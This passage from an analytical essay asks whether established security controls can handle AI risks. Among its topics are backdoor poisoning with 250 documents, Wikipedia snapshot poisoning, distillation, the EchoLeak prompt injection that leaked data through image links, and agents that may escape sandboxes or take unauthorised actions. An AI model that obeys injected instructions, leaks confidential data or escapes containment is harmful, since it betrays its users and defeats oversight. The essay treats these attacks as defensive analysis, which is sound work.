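Anyone can vandalise a Wikipedia article, and editors often undo the damage within minutes. But people who train models on Wikipedia use official snapshots. Snapshots of the English edition begin on the 1st and 20th of each month and copy the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict, to within about 30 minutes, when a given article would be copied. An attacker who edits the article just before it is copied gets the edit into the snapshot permanently, even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimate this could work for 6.5 percent of English articles, though edit limits and bans would probably keep an actual attacker well below that.

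A hash would not reveal the problem here, because the snapshot is an exact copy of what Wikipedia contained at that moment. Data provenance, a record of where data came from and who has handled it since, would not reveal it either, because the record would correctly list Wikipedia as the source. If a source turns out to be bad, good provenance records do help a developer find everything that came from it, although removing its influence from a finished model may mean retraining.

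Carlini and colleagues suggest holding back each snapshot until trusted moderators' corrections have been applied. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. This is also an ordinary control, much like quarantining a suspicious email, but it depends on a moderator who can recognise the problem. General collections of web pages have no trusted snapshot or moderator.

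### Backdoors from 250 documents

Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each one's training data.

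Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. This was meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data, whereas 0.1 percent would have been about 155,000 documents of that length.

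The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. It did not leak data or make the model obey an attacker. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, they made a model switch from English to German. They also poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training, so that a model complied with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

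The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Their largest model was also small by commercial standards, so applying the result to the biggest models is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

These findings weaken the case for relying on dilution, as many developers may have done without planning to. Ordinary testing is a poor substitute, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger sees a normal model. Filtering the data would probably catch pages of random word fragments, but an attacker with another goal, such as making a model less fair to one group, could write fluent text that a filter might miss. Souly and colleagues cite work in which attackers taught a model a particular response without including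 that response in the training data.

Defenders have one advantage because they can inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has committed to an attack. Ordinary controls are also more practical for fine-tuning data, which often comes from contractors, than for web data. A company can vet its contractors, restrict who may submit examples and have a second person review them, but it can't apply these controls to everyone who publishes a web page.

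### Theft of a model's weights

A trained model's parameters, usually called its weights, are stored in files like any other data. Someone who steals them can run the model without paying, strip out its safeguards and use its gradients to craft adversarial examples. A company protects weights with the same controls it uses for any trade secret. It encrypts the files, limits who can reach them, logs every access and watches for unusual transfers.

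Limiting outgoing traffic protects model weights better than most secrets, because the files are so large. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. If the company caps outgoing traffic from the servers that hold it at 100 megabits per second, a thief who uses the whole connection needs about 22 hours to copy the model, but could copy a password database in seconds.

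The remaining difficulties are familiar too. Servers need the weights in usable form to run the model, so encrypting the stored files doesn't stop an intruder who controls those servers. Theft is also permanent, because a company can't revoke stolen weights the way it can replace a stolen password. This makes prevention more important but doesn't require a new kind of prevention, and the extension view is strongest here.

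### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also copy a model without touching its files. The linear classifier from the discussion of adversarial examples has a weight for each of 10,000 pixels. Suppose it reports its score. If an attacker sends a black image with a single white pixel, the score is that pixel's weight. After 10,000 such images, one for each pixel, the attacker has the whole model. Every image was valid, and the attacker had permission to send it. Returning only a label, as Proofpoint could have done, slows the attack because a label reveals less than a score.

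A competitor can collect a large language model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Developers also distil their own models to make cheaper versions. According to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, but it can pass on selected skills.

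Access control limits who can send a query and what the query can reach, but a ban on distillation restricts what customers do with the answers. Two customers can send the same question, one to learn chemistry and the other to train a rival model, and nothing in the request distinguishes them, so the ban is hard to enforce. The CERT Coordination Center's definition of a vulnerability still fits, because the second customer violates an explicit policy, the company's terms of use.

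A high volume of queries can reveal that someone is distilling a model, but not reliably. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed. Lawfare mentions an attack on Google's Gemini that took 100,000 queries. AsiaOne describes a much smaller project, in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. A single account making 100 queries a day could collect 5,000 answers in 50 days.

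### The US advisory on distillation

The fullest official account is a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. They say the companies hid behind resellers and proxies, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one.

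Much of this conduct is ordinary account abuse. Using a proxy to get around a regional ban is unauthorised access, and stricter identity checks would stop some of it. Two of the agencies' three recommendations are also standard practice: monitoring for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their full allowance, and sharing findings with other providers.

The agencies' other, more unusual recommendation is that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data. Security teams have long used decoys against intruders, but here the decoy is the product itself. If the company suspects the wrong customer, that customer gets worse answers than they paid for and may never find out. The company would give up some integrity to protect confidentiality. The agencies also report that distillers already test answer quality to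 detect such countermeasures.

China rejected the accusations. A foreign ministry spokesperson urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li also object that the agencies provided no evidence.

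That objection has some merit. The advisory lists many models and dates but doesn't include the records behind them, and some of the dates are wrong. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The campaigns may still have happened despite these errors, and Anthropic had described similar ones months earlier.

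Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, notes that in the same month the US Justice Department argued in court that training AI on copyrighted text without a licence is fair use. Klaassen thinks the US government can't consistently defend that and also treat distillation, or training on a model's answers, as an attack. AsiaOne points out that distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. A security team can enforce its company's terms without settling this argument, but the outcome affects what help it can expect from the law.

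### What the companies did

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attack that got past ordinary controls. OpenAI's models write out reasoning that the company keeps hidden from users, partly because competitors could learn from it. The campaign's operators extracted this reasoning by manipulating their conversations with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

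Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the methods include stopping users from editing conversation history, which made hidden reasoning harder to extract, and separating older models from newer ones. Both use familiar security ideas, protecting records from tampering and isolating systems, but applying them required understanding how language models leak.

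The range matters because a 90 percent cut leaves distillers with ten times as much data as a 99 percent cut. Anthropic can also measure only the harvesting it recognises. The new defences may have had a wider effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports delays to Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, but it attributes them both to these defences and to restrictions on computing power, so how much the defences contributed is unknown.

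Distillers can also get around these defences by buying conversations that other people have already had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct querying. The buyer never queries the model, so the company has no request to refuse.

### What a model reveals about its training data

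A model's answers can also reveal private information about the people in its training data. In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record works out whether the developer trained the model on it. If a hospital trained the model on the records of patients with HIV, an attacker who learns that someone's record was used also learns that the person has HIV.

The attack works because training reduces the model's error on the training examples, so the error there tends to be lower than on new ones. The attacker submits the record and guesses that it was in the training data if

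$$L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) < \tau$$

where $L$ is the error, as before, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the attacker chooses. Many such attacks do little better than a coin toss on average, but the average can mislead. Suppose an attack with a strict threshold picks out only 5 in 100 of the people whose records the developer used, and wrongly picks 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. If the two groups are equally large, the attack misses nearly everybody, yet 98 percent of the people it does pick were in the data.

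Ordinary controls help only partly. Encrypting the patient records doesn't prevent the leak, because it comes from the model. Removing names doesn't help either, because the attacker already knows whose record it is. Limiting queries, hiding confidence scores and training the model to memorise less all make the attack harder, but none guarantees protection.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does give one. It requires some randomness in training, so that the same data can produce different models. A training procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $S$ of possible models,

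$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much privacy a person can lose, and is unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ that limits an adversarial change. The inequality means that adding or removing one person can't multiply the probability of any result by more than $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, that factor is about 2.7. If training without Alice's record has a 10 percent chance of producing a model that harms her, training with it has at most a 27 percent chance. An attacker who is 50 percent sure that Alice is in the data can become at most 73 percent sure. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that limit is 52.5 percent.

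Differential privacy makes results less accurate. For example, a hospital can publish the number of patients with a disease after adding random noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, which is about 1.4 patients for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 14 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Neither amount matters in a city of 100,000 people, but noise of 14 patients makes the count useless on a ward of 30.

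To train a model privately, developers usually limit how much any one example can change the parameters at each step, then add noise to the combined change. They also tend to use a slightly weaker definition of privacy, which adds a tiny constant to the right-hand side of the inequality. The noise is small for each parameter but adds up across the model. Suppose a model has a million parameters, each step uses 100 examples, each example's change is capped at a length of 1, and the noise added to each parameter's total has a standard deviation of 1. After averaging, the useful change has a length of at most 1, while the noise has a length of about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}/100$, or 10. With 10,000 examples per step, the noise falls to 0.1. Private training therefore needs a lot of data or produces a less accurate model, and accuracy often falls most for small groups.

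Differential privacy's guarantee covers one person's record at a time. It holds even if someone steals the weights, but it doesn't stop a competitor from copying what the model can do. In principle it also limits poisoning, because no single record can have much influence, but the limit weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. With $k$ poisoned records, the probability of any outcome can change by a factor of up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$, which for 250 documents at $\varepsilon = 1$ is more than $10^{108}$.

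Differential privacy is older than the current dispute and has already been adopted as a control. Researchers defined it in 2006 for publishing statistics from databases, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. NIST's 2020 catalogue lists it as an option under de-identification, and the notes on that entry mention machine-learning classifiers as one use. Supporters of the distinct-controls view could fairly point out that no firewall or access list does anything similar, and that differential privacy changes the training itself. Applying it to a large model also takes skills that few security teams have.

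The catalogue entry sets no value for $\varepsilon$, however, so an organisation that chose $\varepsilon = 8$ could truthfully report that it uses differential privacy. At that value, an attacker who was 50 percent sure that Alice was in the data could become up to 99.97 percent sure without breaking the guarantee. Actual attacks usually fall well short of that limit, but the guarantee itself would give her little protection.

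## Can existing controls contain prompt injection?

Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an attack on databases. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that both attacks exploit the mistake of joining trusted commands and untrusted text into one string. Programmers have known for years how to prevent SQL injection easily and completely, so it matters a good deal whether a similar remedy would work for language models.

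### How a parameterised query stops SQL injection

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. Suppose a shop's website has a box where customers type their surname to see their orders, and a careless programmer builds the command by pasting in whatever the customer types. For a customer called Jones, the database receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Jones'
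```

The quotation marks show the database where the surname begins and ends. But an attacker can type quotation marks too. If the attacker enters `x' OR '1'='1`, the command becomes:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The database takes the attacker's first quotation mark as the end of the surname and reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, every order in the table meets the condition, and the attacker sees them all.

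The programmer could reject any input that contains a quotation mark, but that would lock out customers called O'Brien. A parameterised query avoids the problem by sending the command and the surname separately. The program first sends the command with a gap in it:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?
```

The database works out the steps of this command and fixes them before it receives the surname. It can compare the surname with those in the table but can't read it as part of the command. It looks for a customer literally named `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody, and O'Brien gets the right orders. The method works for every possible input, including tricks nobody has invented yet, because the database has finished reading commands by the time the input arrives.

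### Hidden text in a CV

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 against expecting a remedy like this for language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs against the employer's requirements. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The software pastes the CV in after the employer's instruction, as the careless programmer pasted in the surname, and the model may obey the candidate.

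The employer can't send the CV separately, because a language model has only one input. It turns the whole prompt into a sequence of tokens and estimates, for each possible next token, the probability

$$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n)$$

The employer's instruction might be tokens 1 to 40 and the CV tokens 41 to 900. Nothing in the formula marks the first 40 as commands and the rest as data, so it has no equivalent of the question mark in the SQL command. Developers can put labels around the CV or train the model to prioritize the employer's instruction. Both make the attack harder, but the labels are also tokens, and the model usually, but not always, follows them.

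David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. This conclusion applies to current language models, and a future design with a separate input for data could change it. David C advises organisations to distrust products that promise to "stop" prompt injection and to avoid relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always reword the instruction. For the same reason, Willison considers even a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks inadequate.

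The 2025 paper *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that many published defences have failed against attackers who adapted to them. Willison (2025) covers the paper in *Prompt injection*.

The NCSC therefore advises accepting that the model will sometimes follow the wrong person's instructions and limiting what can happen when it does. The limits should be deterministic, meaning that ordinary software enforces them the same way whatever the model produces. If the remaining risk is still too high, David C says, the job may not suit a language model. SQL injection took a long time to bring under control even though a complete remedy existed. David C says it peaked around 2010, after a decade of break-ins, and fears that companies now adding AI to most of their software will repeat the pattern.

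### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase refers to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, which is still cited in recent work on AI agents, such as *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026). Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the computer's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file.

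Hardy's remedy was a capability, an unforgeable token that names a file and grants the right to use it. A user who wants the compiler to save output to a file must give it a token for that file. The user in Hardy's story would have had no token for the billing file, and so could not have made the compiler write to it.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the same failure for AI agents. Let $R$ be the set of permitted pairs, each consisting of someone and something they may use. An employee asks an agent to list everyone's salary, and the agent complies although

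$$(\text{employee}, \text{salary database}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (\text{agent}, \text{salary database}) \in R$$

Existing access control can prevent an employee from using prompt injection to make an AI agent do something the employee isn't permitted to do. Software outside the model checks the employee's permissions instead of the agent's and refuses the request if the employee lacks permission, however the employee words it.

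The same check does not stop an instruction that arrives in an email from a stranger. The logged-in user is entitled to read their own files and send messages, so the software allows the assistant to do both on their behalf. It could refuse only if it could detect that the instruction came from the stranger. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, so it could not search the user's files.

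Hardy fixed the compiler, a classical confused deputy, by changing how it received its authority rather than by making it better at spotting suspicious file names. The NCSC now recommends roughly the same approach for language models. David C's contrast between these models and classical confused deputies, which programmers can fix, is therefore weaker than it sounds.

### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows what a confused deputy can do in a widely used product. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. Aim Labs, a security group, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025).

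Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak* (2025). An outsider with no access to Copilot sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot. Later the employee asks Copilot about something sensitive. Copilot reads the email along with the relevant files, follows the instructions and puts confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser fetches the image, it sends the address containing that information out of the company. The employee doesn't have to click on anything.

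Microsoft already had three defences: a classifier that looked for prompt injection, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser policy that blocked content from unapproved domains. The attack got past all three, and the data left through an approved domain. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a paper on limiting what agents may do, proves that this is a general problem. A monitor that checks only who may send data where, and not what the data is or how much is sent, can't prevent leaks through a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders.

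Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw received a CVE identifier and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). Traditional vulnerability management worked well once someone had found the flaw, but the fix applied to one product, and Willison had seen similar attacks on a dozen others.

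Microsoft's advisory called the flaw "AI command injection", which puts it in a family that security teams have known for decades, while Aim Labs said it belonged to a new class of vulnerability, the "LLM Scope Violation".

Willison attributes data theft through prompt injection to a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, and ordinary access or network restrictions can do that. But an email assistant is useful largely because it has all three: it reads private mail, some of it from strangers, and it can reply.

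### How CaMeL separates plans from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is designed to keep such an assistant useful without relying on the model to resist injections. It combines three old ideas. Least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, gives each part of a system only the access it needs. Isolation separates a part that might be compromised from the rest. Information-flow control labels data and keeps the labels in place as programs copy and combine it, so a secret is still marked secret after someone pastes it into another file.

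The design starts from Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. The privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language, along these lines:

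```
notes    = get_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined("document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch(title)
send(document, to=address)
```

The program is complete before the notes are opened. If they contain an instruction to delete the user's files, it may well alter the quarantined model's output, but that model cannot delete anything, and the program has no line that deletes files.

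Debenedetti and colleagues found a flaw in Willison's proposal. Someone who can edit the notes can write a false address for Bob, and the assistant will send the document there, even though no step has been added to the program. CaMeL deals with this by running the program in its own interpreter, which attaches labels called capabilities to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The address comes from the notes, so it carries the notes' label. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks the labels against a security policy, which might allow documents to go only to addresses the user already trusts. If the address fails the check, the interpreter refuses to send the document or asks the user.

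### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) states CaMeL's guarantee in terms of control-flow integrity, a property from conventional software security that confines a program to paths fixed in advance. The user's request and other trusted information determine the plan. Untrusted data can influence which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but can't add a new one. If the plan says to pay invoices under £1,000 and refer larger ones to a manager, an attacker can get a false invoice paid by making it out for £999, but can't use it to make the agent change the payroll. The security policies also restrict which data may go into each action.

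The guarantee doesn't cover whether the data is true, so an attacker who controls the notes can still choose which document Bob receives, or change what a summary contains, if the policy allows it. The guarantee also depends on somebody writing good policies and keeping them up to date. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that this burdens users, and that people who have to approve too many actions may start approving everything. Willison, after two decades in application security, still finds such policies hard to think through.

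Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the guarantee can fail when agents pass work to each other. In their demonstration, one agent read a database of job applicants, a second summarised the result, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. CaMeL protected each agent, but the second included the summary in its written request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. An instruction hidden in the database reached the third agent as a trusted command, and that agent emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

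The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for untrusted values. The agent that plans the work never reads the untrusted channel. This is much the same idea as the parameterised query. It builds a boundary between commands and data around the model rather than inside it.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested attacks on groups of agents, using five models. The attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 percent with multi-CaMeL. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

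*The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) found that CaMeL hindered the agent's work much more, with only 27.5 percent of tasks completed. An established set of attacks all failed even without a defence because the model was recent, which is evidence that models become harder to fool without any change in their basic design. A new set of attacks succeeded 17.5 percent of the time against the undefended model and 2.5 percent of the time with CaMeL. PromptArmor, which screens outside content before the agent reads it, let through 7.5 percent of attacks, and the agent completed 90 percent of tasks. All these figures are multiples of 2.5 percent, which suggests a set of about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor.

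*AutoDojo* (2026) tested the system-level defences CaMeL and DRIFT and reported attack success rates mostly below 3 percent. Task completion ranged from about 26 to 67 percent, depending on the model and the defence. In tests in *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

On the November figures, CaMeL looks like a poor bargain for most purposes. If 1 percent of tasks involve an attack, and a successful attack does $k$ times as much harm as a completed task does good, the two defences are equally valuable when

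$$0.90 - 0.01 \times 0.075\,k = 0.275 - 0.01 \times 0.025\,k$$

which gives $k = 1{,}250$. Below that, PromptArmor is the better choice. But the calculation assumes that attackers don't adapt to the filter. If an attacker learned to get past PromptArmor every time while CaMeL's rate stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 64. Leaking a company's confidential mail could easily do more than 64 times as much harm as a good summary does good, though choosing the wrong restaurant probably wouldn't.

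### Six patterns for building agents

CaMeL is the most elaborate of several ways to restrict an agent. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they ask what useful work more limited agents can do safely. Their guiding rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

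| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside content | Change what goes into an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the wrong answer for its own document |
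| Dual model | A planning model handles results from a quarantined model without reading them | Supply a false value, such as a wrong address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the removal |

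The patterns near the top of the table are simple enough for many existing products. A customer-service chatbot that only fetches an order or opens the password page can be an action selector, which an ordinary programmer could build in an afternoon. Of the ten applications that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine, the software-engineering agent is probably the hardest to restrict, because it has to read other people's code and documentation and then act on what it learns. Only one of the six patterns, the dual model, fits it.

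For CV screening, they recommend map-reduce or the dual model. With map-reduce, a separate model scores each CV and can return only a number. Hidden text in one CV therefore can't lower a rival's score or send emails, but it can still raise its own candidate's score, which was the NCSC's original example. Limiting what the model can do afterwards doesn't prevent this, because the wrong score is itself the harm to the employer. The employer would do better to have the software extract only text that a person could see, and to have someone read the shortlisted CVs, who might notice an instruction written in plain view.

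Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also advise every developer to adopt general precautions, such as running actions in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and asking users to confirm sensitive ones. Like the CaMeL paper, they express concern about approval fatigue. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

### Official advice in 2026

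Government agencies have mostly told organisations to apply security practices they already know. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with other governments' agencies, lists prompt injection among the weaknesses that agents inherit from language models. It strongly recommends fitting the risks of agents into an organisation's existing security arrangements, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The NCSC's guidance, also from May 2026, recommends giving agents the least access they need for the shortest time. It adds that an agent is not ready for use if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

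*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the more detailed interim advice that the NCSC issued in August after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. For riskier uses, the NCSC advises organisations to run agents in sandboxes, block unapproved network connections, and give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials. Organisations should also log what agents do, be able to stop them immediately, and not rely solely on safeguards built into the model.

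Almost every item on that list would be familiar to a security engineer from 2010. The main exception is a warning that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them and escape from a sandbox. Engineers have long built sandboxes to hold malicious programs, but an organisation installs an agent to do real work, so it can't cut the agent off from everything valuable.

OWASP's 2026 list of risks to language-model applications, published in August, takes a similar approach. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

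1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption, which means uncontrolled use that runs up costs, blocks other users or lets someone copy the model
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure, or leaks of the instructions and other background that an application gives its model
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the similarity searches that choose documents for a model to read
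10. Improper output handling, or passing a model's output to other software without checking it

Several of these are familiar security problems. Security teams have dealt with compromised suppliers and unchecked output for decades, and they can limit consumption with quotas and timeouts. Misinformation fits traditional security worst. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), an article by a company that sells tests for AI agents, reports that misinformation also had the largest gap between its rank in the practitioner vote, which was near the bottom, and its rank in the incident record, which was near the top.

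According to Respan, OWASP agrees with the NCSC that no defence against prompt injection is a clean equivalent to a parameterised query. OWASP's main advice, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions and to restrict what the model may do and what its output can reach. For excessive agency, OWASP recommends fewer tools, tools that do less, and narrower permissions. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, wants "enforceable controls" on what AI systems can access, decide and do, according to OWASP's announcement. OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help organisations apply such controls while an agent is running.

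### Extension or new control?

Both sides can cite these designs as evidence. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, presents CaMeL as an application of security engineering, and Willison praises it for using "tried-and-proven concepts from security engineering" instead of adding more AI. On this reading, engineers are treating the model like any other unreliable component by building safeguards around it.

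Supporters of distinct controls can cite Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who call traditional application security frameworks "ill-equipped" for the vulnerabilities that agents create. They can also point out that nobody divided a program into a planner and a quarantined reader before language models made it necessary, and that a payroll system would have no use for CaMeL's interpreter or multi-CaMeL's two channels.

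Copilot is a useful test of existing controls because it already followed least privilege as most organisations understand it. It could read only what the employee could read. The NIST catalogue lists both least privilege and information-flow enforcement, but it would not obviously have required more. To stop EchoLeak by design, Microsoft would have had to restrict Copilot according to both who was logged in and whose text it was reading. Least privilege is an old principle, but few organisations that had adopted it would have thought to apply it this way.

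The difference also affects who can apply each control. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that organisations using agents can draw on established controls such as sandboxes, least privilege and monitoring, while developers still have work to do on prompt injection. A security team can put a purchased assistant in a sandbox or remove its access to outside email without knowing how the model works. It generally can't split the assistant into two models or make it track where each piece of data came from, because only the company that builds the assistant can make those changes. If that company doesn't, customers can protect themselves only by limiting what the assistant can do.

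## Is algorithmic bias a security problem?

A bank encrypts its loan model, restricts access to it and checks its files for tampering. No intruder has ever got in, and the service has never gone down. The model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 300 of 1,000 from group B.

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, use two standard measures of such gaps. The statistical parity difference is the gap between the approval rates. If $\hat{Y} = 1$ means that the model approves an applicant, then

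$$\text{SPD} = \big|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B)\big| = |0.60 - 0.30| = 0.30$$

US hiring guidelines instead divide the rates, so group B's rate is 0.5 times group A's. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb for hiring, not lending, and Maurer (2026) reports in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* that the agency behind it has proposed rescinding it.

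Neither figure shows whether applicants with the same prospects had the same chance of a loan. The equalized odds difference does. It compares the groups twice, once among people who would repay ($Y = 1$) and once among people who would default ($Y = 0$), and takes the larger gap:

$$\text{EOD} = \max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \big|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, B)\big|$$

Suppose 600 people in each group would repay. In group A, 480 of them get loans, along with 120 people who would default. In group B, the numbers are 240 and 60. The model approves 80 percent of the people who would repay in group A but only 40 percent in group B. Among those who would default, it approves 30 percent in group A and 15 percent in group B. The larger gap is 0.40. The bank can only estimate this figure because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

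No confidentiality, integrity or availability control has failed here. The applications stayed confidential, the model's files match their hashes, and every applicant got an answer. Input validation accepted the forms because they were valid. The logs contain all the evidence of the gap, but a reviewer looking for unusual activity would find none because the model has behaved this way since its first day.

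### The case for treating bias as a vulnerability

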